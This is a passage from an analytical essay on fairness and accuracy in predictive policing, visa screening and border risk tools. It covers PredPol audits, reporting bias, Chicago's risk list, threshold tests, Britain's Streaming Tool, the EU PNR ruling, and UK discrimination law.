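PredPol said that it used neither arrests nor drug offences. Most crime reports come from the public anyway. According to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of reports and police at the scene make about 6%.

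Crime reports from the public weaken the feedback loop considerably, because they also come from districts that nobody patrols. If two districts have crime rates of 10% and 20%, and the software gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, the formula of Ensign and colleagues sends 73% of patrols to the second district instead of the correct 67%, which is a distortion but not a runaway loop. But the formula assumes that the public is equally likely to report a crime in every district.

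Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova dropped this assumption in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). They used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, where the share of victims who had reported the crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 one-square-kilometre areas as hot spots.

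Usaquén had the city's highest victimization rate and its lowest reporting rate. It received 20% of the hot spots that its actual crime justified, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126%. A grid square in another low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. Differences in reporting were enough to produce these gaps, without biased officers or a feedback loop.

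American evidence suggests that minorities report some crimes more often than other groups do. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by black offenders on black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations of offender and victim. Software trained on victims' reports could therefore overstate crime in a black neighbourhood because its residents call the police more readily.

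Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate helps only partly. In the simulation, it gave many districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places, because reporting also varies within a district. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. This can show where the records look unusual, but not how much crime is missing from them.

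Officers may also override an algorithm's correction for differences in reporting rates. *All Cops Are Bayesian* describes an experiment in which officers judged which of several neighbourhoods had more crime. Their accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when they needed to adjust crime reports for reporting rates, and a third of them ignored the rates. Officers who failed to make this adjustment also overrode an algorithm that had made it.

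### Two audits of PredPol

PredPol left millions of its predictions on an unprotected server, where journalists found them. The Markup (2021), a US news organisation, analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 cities and counties from 2018 to 2021. In each jurisdiction, it compared the most targeted 5% of neighbourhoods with the jurisdiction as a whole. The targeted neighbourhoods had a larger Black share of the population in 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, a larger Latino share in 21 and a larger white share in 8. They had a larger share of low-income households in 27.

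This is a test of flag-rate parity, and it drew the usual objection. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, doubted that the analysis showed much and complained that it treated residents of dangerous neighbourhoods as pawns without preferences of their own. PredPol's founders had developed a version of the algorithm that spread patrols more evenly between ethnic groups but was somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that this version would give less protection to the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

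Singal is right that flagging some areas more than others doesn't prove bias when crime rates may differ. But PredPol couldn't prove that its flags were justified either, since its evidence about crime rates came from the same police records as the flags. It is also unclear how much the flags mattered, because in the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrests in an area were no more common on days when PredPol flagged it.

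The other audit, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), measured precision. A patrol can deter a burglar and make a correct forecast look wrong, so a clean test needs predictions that police did not act on. The audit examined 23,631 such predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. Only 0.6% of the predictions of robbery or aggravated assault matched a reported crime of that type, in that place and on that shift. For burglary, the figure was 0.1%.

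The Markup called this "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", which is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a randomly placed square the size of the reporters' would match a robbery or assault about 0.05% of the time. The software's predictions matched roughly ten times as often as that, and for burglary about twice as often as chance. Beating chance is easy, though, because crime clusters on a few streets that officers already know. And when only 0.6% of predictions for an area and a shift match a crime, a prediction gives an officer no reason to suspect anyone there.

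Plainfield's records also didn't show whether an officer on patrol had found a crime or the public had reported it, so the city could not have applied the correction for feedback.

PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product. Police still use place-based prediction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England among its examples of deployed systems.

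### The Los Angeles field trial

Both audits looked at predictions that police may have ignored. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 marked squares. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a human analyst, and officers didn't know which.

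| Arrests in the marked squares | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

*Totals for the three divisions, with one division's algorithm days adjusted to match its number of analyst days.*

Black people's share of these arrests rose from 49% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arrests roughly doubled, but so did reported crimes in the squares, because the algorithm was better at predicting where crimes would occur. Across the three divisions, arrests of black people fell slightly. The software apparently shifted arrests into the squares without increasing the total.

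This is the best evidence that a system based on reported crime need not make arrests more unequal in the short run, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence of fairness. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have been biased themselves, and the paper says the trial could not establish whether the arrests were biased. Arrests make up only 1.6% of the force's contacts with the public, and the trial did not count stops and searches. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the analysts and the algorithm took turns from day to day and could draw on the same growing records. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the algorithm.

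Researchers have studied the long-term effects of predictive policing only in simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive software was more accurate than traditional hot-spot maps and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The results of an audit in one city are therefore a poor guide to bias in another.

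How much a biased map harms people depends on what officers do when they arrive. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues mention, 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 24% to 34% in the targeted places. If those patrols were unequally distributed, the neighbourhoods without them may have had more reason to complain than the neighbourhoods that received them.

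### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police scored people instead of places. Their Strategic Subject List estimated who was likely to become a "party to violence", meaning to shoot someone or be shot. The list mixed people who needed protection with people police might want to arrest, as a camera watchlist does when it includes missing people.

*Predictions Put Into Practice* (2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot of the list, which then had 426 names, by comparing the people on it with similar people who were not. Being listed made no difference to whether someone became the victim of a shooting, but it made them more likely to be arrested for one. The study suggests some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, anyone who later checked the list against arrest records would have counted arrests it had caused as correct predictions.

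Murder is different because nearly every case enters the records, whether or not the victim's neighbours trust the police, so the forecasts of victims could be tested. Of 405 people murdered between March 2013 and March 2014, three were on the list, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about AI failures. That is a true positive rate of 0.7%. People on the list were still nearly 50 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident of a city of 2.7 million, though three deaths are too few for a reliable estimate. The list did identify people in danger, but it didn't protect them.

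The police later extended the scores to many more people. The *Chicago Sun-Times* found in 2017 that 85% of those with the highest scores were Black men, some without any violent record. The programme received $3.8 million in federal grants before the city ended it in November 2019, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The office called the scores unreliable and the officers' training inadequate.

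### Hit rates and the threshold test

A search, unlike a patrol, usually shows at once whether the officer's suspicion was right. Policing therefore has its own fairness test, which compares how often searches of different groups find something (the hit rate). If officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, a larger share of the searches of black drivers should find nothing. The test doesn't rely on arrests as a measure of crime.

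Infra-marginality can make hit rates misleading, so Simoiu and colleagues designed a *threshold test* to estimate how much suspicion officers require before they search a driver. The test assumes that an officer who stops a driver judges how likely the driver is to be carrying contraband, and searches if that probability exceeds some threshold. A computer then looks for the thresholds and distributions of risk that best reproduce the search rates and hit rates in the data.

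Many combinations of thresholds and spreads of risk could produce a single police department's figures, so the test analyses many departments together. It lets the thresholds vary freely but assumes that the spread of risk differs between ethnic groups in a similar way in every department.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. Officers found contraband on about 32% of the white drivers they searched, 29% of the black drivers and 19% of the Hispanic drivers. The estimated search thresholds were about 15% for white drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers, so officers searched black drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. Hit rates alone would show almost no difference in how officers treated these two groups.

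The result depends on the assumptions about risk, which nobody can check directly. The test also covers only what happens after the stop, so it can't determine whether officers had good reason to pull the driver over. It can show that two thresholds differ, but not whether 7% or even 15% is enough to justify a search.

If software recommended the searches, an auditor would know its threshold and would instead need to check whether its scores were calibrated. The auditor could use search results to check the scores of drivers whom officers searched. To check everyone else's scores, the police would have to search some drivers at random, including many they had no reason to suspect.

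## Do the criteria work for border and visa screening?

Police usually need grounds to search someone in the street, but most countries let border officers question or search travellers without suspicion. Border agencies can therefore do the random searches an auditor would want, but they know much less about the people they keep out.

| System | What a flag can lead to | What could show that the flag was wrong |
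|---|---|---|
| Passenger-record screening | Questioning or a search on arrival | The questioning or search |
| Visa and travel-authorisation rules | Closer scrutiny, delay or refusal | Timely departure, but only for people admitted |
| Sorting of enforcement cases | An investigation or removal from the country | The investigation |
| Detention risk scores | Detention until a hearing | Attendance at the hearing, but only for people released |
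| Identity checks | A stop or detention | Reliable documents |

### The law itself sorts people by nationality

Immigration law openly treats people differently because of their nationality. Citizens may enter their own country however risky they seem, while some foreigners need a visa and others do not. In June 2025, President Trump barred most citizens of Chad from entering the United States. The proclamation cited an overstay rate of 49.54% for Chadians on business and tourist visas, so even by that figure about half had left on time.

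Flag-rate parity between nationalities would conflict with these laws, whichever classifier is used. But nationality is closely linked to ethnicity, so a rule that does not use race can still flag mostly black or Asian applicants. Parity makes more sense among people with the same legal status. If British citizens of Pakistani descent face more checks than other British citizens at the same airport, immigration law cannot explain the difference.

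An audit of a visa tool can also miss the largest inequality, which is between people who need a visa and people who don't. People from visa-free countries never apply, so the audit compares applicants only with one another.

### Nobody learns what refused applicants would have done

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for a visa, and that the authorities know exactly who leaves on time.

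| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 400 |
| Admitted | 950 | 600 |
| Overstayed | 38 | 24 |
| Overstay rate among those admitted | 4% | 4% |
| Possible false positive rate | 0% to 5.2% | 0% to 41% |

The false positive rate here is the share of people refused among those who would have left on time. If all 400 people refused from country Y would have overstayed, the rate is zero. If none would have, it is 41% (400 of 976). The true base rate of overstaying among Y's applicants could be anything from 2.4% to 42.4%. The equal overstay rates among those admitted don't narrow that range, so Y's applicants might even be less likely to overstay than X's.

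A bank can reduce the same gap in its data by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. A state could also admit a random sample of people it would normally refuse, or compare strict officials with lenient ones who handle similar cases.

Britain has a small, accidental sample of this kind. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that reviewers overturned 4,229 visa refusals between January 2024 and June 2025, including 391 for short-term students, who come to learn English. Managers said that a "very high percentage" of these students claimed asylum after arriving. This suggests that the officials who first refused them were often right to doubt that they came to study. But people who ask for a review may differ from those who don't, and claiming asylum is not the same as overstaying. Some of the students may have been refugees entitled to protection.

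The Home Office does not know what happened to many of the people it admitted either. It has no estimate of the number of overstayers and has published no exit-check data since 2020. Its records miss some departures through Ireland, so people who left on time can look like overstayers. It therefore counts notices telling overstayers they are liable to removal, but that number depends on which overstayers officers find, just as arrest figures depend on where police patrol.

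The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began registering foreign travellers in October 2025, should provide better records of who overstays, but it can't show what refused applicants would have done if admitted.

### Britain's visa streaming tool

From 2015, the Home Office used software called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes how the rating affected officials' work. At the Croydon office, the daily target for visit visas was 22.5 decisions on red applications, 27 on amber or 54 on green. In a 7.5-hour day, that allowed 20 minutes for a red application and about eight for a green one. Officials needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when there was no adverse information.

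Inspectors were satisfied that officials did not automatically refuse applications rated red. They were less sure that officials considered every green application on its merits, since Croydon granted 99.5% of them. That figure is also poor evidence that the tool was accurate. Officials had little time and had to take an extra step if they disagreed with a green rating, so their decisions were not an independent check on it.

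The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court. It argued that the tool discriminated by race because it gave higher risk scores to people whose nationality was on a list of "suspect" nationalities, according to the summary in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The charity also argued that the tool created a feedback loop, because refusing people of a listed nationality helped to justify keeping that nationality on the list.

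As with police patrols, officials find more forged documents where they check more applications. If forgeries are equally common in applications from two countries, but officials check 80% of applications from one and 20% from the other, applicants from the first country will appear in the records to be four times as likely to submit forgeries.

The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, "pending a redesign", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The BBC reported that the Home Office rejected campaigners' description of it as "speedy boarding for white people". No court ruled on whether the tool discriminated, and its error rates for each nationality remain unknown.

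Its replacement is now called the Complexity Application Routing Solution, and ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* examined its interim form. The system sorts applications into complex and non-complex. Between January 2024 and June 2025 it classed 896,185 visit visa applications, or 21.2%, as complex. According to Tuckett, its risk profiles rely mainly on records of asylum claims by people who had received visas and of refusals for deception. They leave out overstaying because the data are too poor.

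Records of refusals for deception can create the same loop as before. Visa officials do not produce asylum claims in this way, but people from dangerous countries have more reason to make them. A profile that predicts asylum claims accurately will therefore tend to flag people who need asylum.

The Home Office says that the new system does not make decisions. Tuckett accepts that the system saves resources but points out that it affects how closely officials examine an application. He also says that keeping the profiles secret will lead some people to distrust it. Closer scrutiny can also help an honest applicant, if an official has time to check a document instead of refusing the application because of a doubt. Some officials said that they had to skip such checks to meet their targets.

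### Marriages, removals and travel permits

The Home Office also uses software to decide which couples to investigate for sham marriages when one partner lacks settled status. Its equality assessment, obtained by the legal charity Public Law Project, showed that the tool selected about 20% to 25% of couples involving people from Bulgaria, Greece, Romania or Albania, a higher rate than for most other nationalities. These figures don't show whether the flags were correct. Investigations can provide some evidence of that, so the Home Office could compare hit rates by nationality, though infra-marginality and investigators who expect to find a sham could distort the comparison.

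Another British tool recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. Accepting a recommendation therefore takes less effort than rejecting it, as with the Streaming Tool.

In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *NRC* revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring short-stay visa applicants since 2015 using traits including nationality, sex and age. Applicants with high scores faced a longer and more intensive procedure. The ministry's data protection officer had advised it to stop.

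The EU plans something similar for travellers who don't need a visa. Under a 2018 regulation, they will have to apply for a travel permit through the ETIAS system, which the EU scheduled to start in the last quarter of 2026. Software will compare each application with risk indicators that can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A match leads to a review by an official, not an automatic refusal. The regulation forbids indicators based on race or religion, or based solely on age or sex.

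The EU will derive these indicators partly from overstay rates, which the new entry records should make more reliable, and partly from unusually high refusal rates for particular groups. Using refusal rates could repeat the British feedback loop.

### What the EU's highest court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out detailed rules for such screening in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about airline bookings. Under a 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR), airlines send the booking details of everyone flying into or out of the EU to national passenger information units. The units compare them with databases, such as those of wanted people, and with criteria set in advance by the units. Staff must review every match before passing it on.

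The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) cites European Commission figures showing that staff ruled out at least five of every six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019, a precision of at most 17%. The court held that the system was still suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime because it had identified some dangerous passengers and staff could remove the mistakes. The campaign group EDRi argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that so many errors show the system is unsuitable.

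At a precision of one in six, acting on a match is worthwhile if missing a real case is more than five times as bad as acting needlessly. That is easy to accept for an official's brief check of a booking, but much harder for an arrest. The true precision may be far lower, because the figure counts as correct every match that staff upheld. If only one in ten of the passengers in those matches had been involved in serious crime, the precision would have been 1.7%.

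The directive bars criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion and several other traits, but its list does not include nationality, age or sex. The court read this as a ban on indirect discrimination too, so even neutral criteria must not put people with the listed traits "at a particular disadvantage". This is the closest the judgment comes to a statistical comparison. The court did not ask for equal error rates or flag rates, and it named no other measure or permissible gap.

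A passenger information unit would also struggle to compare ethnic groups, because the directive forbids it to process passenger records that reveal ethnicity. It could compare nationalities where the records include them, but this would not show how the system treats minorities within a country.

The CJEU relied instead on rules about evidence and review:

- The criteria must pick out people who might reasonably be suspected, for example because of how they prepared for a flight, and must include facts that count in a passenger's favour.
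- Units must revise the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.
- Staff need clear standards for reviewing matches, and must drop any match that gives no reasonable suspicion or that they believe to be discriminatory.
- The authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.
- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue, and the court hearing the case must be able to examine them.

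The judgment also restricts machine learning. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result as discriminatory. A model that is fixed after training might meet the requirement for pre-determined criteria, but it would fail on the second point if nobody could explain its results.

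These safeguards depend on what national authorities do. The European Data Protection Board's statement *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) sets out the limits that national laws must respect, including a ban on keeping every passenger's data for five years.

The judgment's approach can also miss unequal errors introduced by the review itself. If reviewers reject most false matches for white passengers but fewer for Arab passengers, the final error rates will be unequal even if the software's were equal. Counting false matches by group before and after the review would reveal this, so error rates would be useful even though the court did not require them to be equal.

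### Detention scores and face scans in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk score in the early 2010s to help decide whom to detain before an immigration hearing. The score estimated whether a person was likely to abscond or endanger the public. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the software in 2017 so that the software could no longer recommend release.

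According to records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it considered low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019. The figures do not separate the effect of the software from the effect of new instructions to officers.

A tool that recommends detention for everyone passes several fairness tests, because its flag rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are 100% for every group. It is useless, since it does not distinguish between people. Once officers follow it, nobody can find out who would have attended a hearing if released.

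In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs taken in the street. It later reported that the app searched about 200 million images. According to the Democratic congressman Bennie Thompson, ICE officials told lawmakers that they treated an apparent match as "definitive" and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing US citizenship. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong.

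Searching a database of that size requires extremely accurate software. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a billion, searching 200 million images would produce a false match for about 18% of people who were not in the database. Equalizing this rate across ethnic groups would not make the matches safe to rely on. A birth certificate is independent evidence of the kind that could have cleared Robert Williams in Detroit. An officer who ignores it removes the safeguard that the European court relied on in its reasoning.

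### How often should officers search the riskiest people?

The main difficulty so far has been that agencies don't know people's true risk. In a 2009 paper, *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, William Press asked how agencies should search for a rare offender if they knew everyone's true risk. He assumed that one person in a population is the offender, that officers can screen people repeatedly, and that they keep no record of whom they have already cleared.

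Let p be the probability that a given person is the offender, and q that person's share of all screenings. It takes 1/q screenings on average to reach any particular person. The expected number of screenings needed to find the offender is therefore

the sum of p / q over everyone

The shares must add up to 1, so screening one person more means screening someone else less. A small increase in q reduces p / q at a rate of p / q². At the best division, this rate is the same for everyone, since otherwise officers could do better by moving some screenings from one person to another. So p / q² is constant, which means that

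q is proportional to √p

A person with four times the risk should face twice as many screenings. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of nine times the risk and three times the screening.

Screening in direct proportion to risk is no better than choosing people at random. If q equals p, each term in the sum is 1, so the total is the number of people in the population, the same as for random screening. Schneier (2009), in *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, quotes Press's explanation that proportional screening "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals".

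Suppose 100 of 1,000 travellers have a higher risk than the rest. The table shows the average number of screenings needed to find the offender.

| Method | Higher risk is 4 times the others' | Higher risk is 100 times the others' |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 931 | 331 |
| Everyone once, riskiest first | 397 | 92 |

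The square-root rule is only slightly better than random screening when the difference in risk is fourfold. Keeping a record of whom officers have cleared helps far more, as the last row shows. Press regards that method as the choice of an all-powerful authority, and at an airport it would fail if someone became dangerous after being cleared.

The rule also does not apply when officers have only one chance. If a bomber may be on the next flight and officers have time to search ten passengers, they are most likely to find him by searching the ten with the highest risk. Press's result concerns offenders, such as smugglers, who pass through checkpoints many times before anyone finds them. It also requires accurate risk estimates, which arrest records and visa refusals may not provide.

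The square-root rule violates all the usual parity criteria. If one group has four times the risk of another, its innocent members are screened twice as often as innocent people in the other group, yet each screening in the riskier group is four times as likely to find the offender. Screening that group even more would lengthen the search, although someone who compared hit rates would conclude that officers were too lenient towards it.

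Press also considers screenings that sometimes fail to recognize the offender. The best share of screenings is then proportional to the square root of risk divided by the chance of recognition. If a scanner is half as reliable at detecting offenders in one group as in another, officers should screen that group about 1.4 times as often at the same level of risk. Innocent people in that group would then be screened more often because the scanner works less well on their group.

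### Offenders who learn the profile

Press treats each person's risk as fixed, but a terrorist organization can respond to profiling by changing whom it recruits. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, quotes New York's police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, who thought racial profiling ineffective because it assumes terrorists will not adapt. Kelly pointed out that the September 11 hijackers had shaved and gone to topless bars to blend in.

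Suppose that group A makes up 10% of passengers and group B the rest, and that officers can search 10% of all passengers.

| Policy | Chance of searching an attacker from A | Chance of searching an attacker from B |
|---|---|---|
| Search all of A and nobody in B | 100% | 0% |
| Search half of A and 5.6% of B | 50% | 5.6% |
| Search 10% of each group | 10% | 10% |

If nearly all attackers come from A and cannot be replaced, the first policy is best. But an organization that knows the policy and can recruit equally easily from both groups will send someone from B. Equal search rates then give the best guaranteed chance of catching the attacker. Security alone is therefore enough to justify flag-rate parity here, much as deterrence justified equal error rates in the model of Jung and colleagues. If recruits from B are harder to find, searching A somewhat more can still be worthwhile, because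 it forces the organization to switch to those recruits.

Keeping the profile secret gives limited protection. In 2002, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss showed that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, see whom officers picked out, and use the others for an attack. Random searches make this harder because passing a check once does not guarantee passing it again.

The same concern appears in the CJEU judgment. The court allowed states to process the records of all passengers on flights from outside the EU, partly because exempting some groups or regions would make the checks easy to evade. But the court was deciding whose records to process, and its reasoning does not require equal numbers of searches afterwards.

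Visa applicants usually can't change their nationality, but they can choose another type of visa. Tuckett reports that applications for British short-term student visas nearly doubled to 13,780 in the year to June 2025, and that managers saw growing abuse of the route. Until April 2025, the rules for that visa did not require applicants to show that they were genuine students. The surge is consistent with people moving to the route with the weakest checks, but doesn't prove that they did. Profiling applicants by nationality would be a poor response because it would also burden genuine students from the same country, who have no other passport.

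## Which legal duties to test for bias apply, and to whom?

No court ruled on whether Britain's visa Streaming Tool discriminated, but an older case about Prague airport shows how judges treat official suspicion of a whole group. From 2001, British immigration officers there questioned passengers bound for the UK to turn back those who meant to claim asylum. They refused 68 of 78 Roma passengers and 14 of 6,170 others, so the refusal rate was nearly 400 times as high for Roma. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the officers had broken the law. Roma made most of the asylum claims, but that was no defence, because the officers had to judge each passenger individually.

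### Two kinds of discrimination

The officers in Prague had committed *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. In the United States this is called disparate treatment. British law allows almost no justification for it, except where the trait is age. The most similar statistical criterion is anti-classification, which requires decisions to ignore the trait. An official who leaves race out of a system but picks another input in order to catch a minority meets that criterion but still commits direct discrimination.

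The ban also blocks some ways of correcting bias in a classifier. Equalizing false positive rates in Broward County, for example, would have meant detaining white defendants at a lower level of risk than black defendants. A British court would almost certainly call that direct discrimination. Using sex to calibrate a score raises the same problem, since a man then gets a higher score than a woman with the same record. American judges have sometimes been more tolerant. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take account of sex because this made the score more accurate, though the defendant had not argued that it violated equal protection.

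*Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, arises when a rule that is the same for everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. In Britain, they must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The usual evidence is a gap in selection rates, so the closest fairness criterion is flag-rate parity, but a court may look at other rates too.

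Suppose people in group A of the first example, which the system flagged at twice the rate of group B, sued the police. The police could reply that half of the flags in each group were correct. The claimants could answer that innocent people in A had a 20% risk of being flagged, compared with 8.9% in B. The judges would then ask whether another system could find as many offenders with less harm to A. They would treat flag rates, precision and false positive rates as evidence, but no particular value of any of them would settle the case.

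### Is the intrusion proportionate?

The European Convention on Human Rights adds a test that doesn't depend on comparing groups. Police and border officers need a clear legal basis to interfere with someone's private life, and the interference must be proportionate. British judges assess proportionality by asking whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected.

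The leading case on face recognition is *Bridges*. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice near South Wales Police cameras in Cardiff, though he was not on a watchlist. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the force may have scanned about 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. The judges found the scanning proportionate because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. They also refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned, reasoning that a very slight impact does not carry more weight because other people were also affected.

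That reasoning makes proportionality a weak check on unequal errors. If a camera system wrongly stops a thousand people for five minutes each, and 800 of them belong to one minority, each person has still suffered only a small intrusion. Proportionality is a stronger check on the choice of threshold, because it includes the question of whether less intrusive means are available. If police can remove most wrong matches by raising the threshold and lose few right ones, the lower threshold is hard to defend as necessary.

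The Convention deals with unequal treatment separately, in Article 14. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), police had refused to let a Chechen lawyer through an internal checkpoint. The European Court of Human Rights held that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin can be justified. This leaves open whether software may give ethnicity, or a close proxy for it, a small weight among many factors.

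### Britain's duty to find out

Proving indirect discrimination by software requires its error rates, which usually only the police or the manufacturer can measure. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, therefore ask who should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. In Britain, the answer depends largely on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* (2010), which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups.

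Bridges won on this point because South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent tests, that its software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. A witness for NEC, the Japanese company that supplied the software, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC would not release the details. Dr Jain, an expert for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without them. The Court of Appeal did not decide between the two witnesses in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It said that NEC's commercial secrecy might be understandable, but that the force could not hand its duty over to the company.

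The Court of Appeal rejected the force's three defences. The force pointed out that there was no evidence of bias in this particular software. The court said this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists so that authorities do not overlook such information. The force also relied on the officer who checks every alert, but people misidentify faces too, and the check gave the force no information about the software. Finally, the force argued that the deployments were only a trial, but the judges thought this made early information all the more important.

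*Bridges* is the strongest legal support for auditing police classifiers anywhere in Britain, but it requires less than a fairness criterion does. The equality duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides. Goudie (2020) notes in *PSED* that the court cared about process because it tends to produce better decisions and makes authorities answerable to the public. The Court of Appeal accepted that once an authority has rigorously considered the matter, it may decide how much weight to give it. A force could therefore find a gap in error rates, consider it carefully and deploy the system anyway. The only remaining legal obstacle would be the ban on indirect discrimination. The judgment also leaves open which rates to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order it to test anything.

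According to Essex Police's own *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), the country has no agreed standard for live face recognition and, until very recently, had no approved or compulsory test. Each force had to make "reasonable endeavours" to get test results from its supplier. Essex began live scans with American results from 2022, provided by its supplier, and commissioned its own studies afterwards. Essex did more than South Wales, but its approach is hard to reconcile with a duty that a force must meet itself before it deploys.

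### The 2026 challenge

The next major case did not address the issue. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. London police had stopped Thompson after the software wrongly matched him to his brother.

The two claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to put cameras and whom to look for. They did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate. The court dismissed the claim in April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows scans only at hot spots for crime or missing persons, at protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be there. The claimants did raise the risk to ethnic minorities, but the arguments and evidence before the judges did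 not persuade them that it made the policy unlawful.

The ruling is therefore no evidence that the Metropolitan Police's system treats groups equally. Writing for Inforrm, William Page calls the neglect of the equality duty a missed opportunity. His account suggests that a fuller case might examine how the force picks crime hot spots. It divides London into hexagons and classes a hexagon as a hot spot if its crime over three years is in the top quarter for its local area. Where the cameras go therefore depends on crime records, which have gaps, even if the face recognition software treats groups equally.

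Thompson has said he intends to appeal. In Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, Hannah Slarks expects discrimination to be "fertile ground" for future claims if claimants bring proper evidence. Panopticon is a blog of the barristers' chambers that supplied two of the force's lawyers, so she has no obvious reason to favour claimants.

In November 2026 the government promised to replace the patchwork of rules with a specific law. The Home Office announced that police technologies would have to be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race, and that a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the measures will be part of a Police Reform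 Bill for England and Wales.

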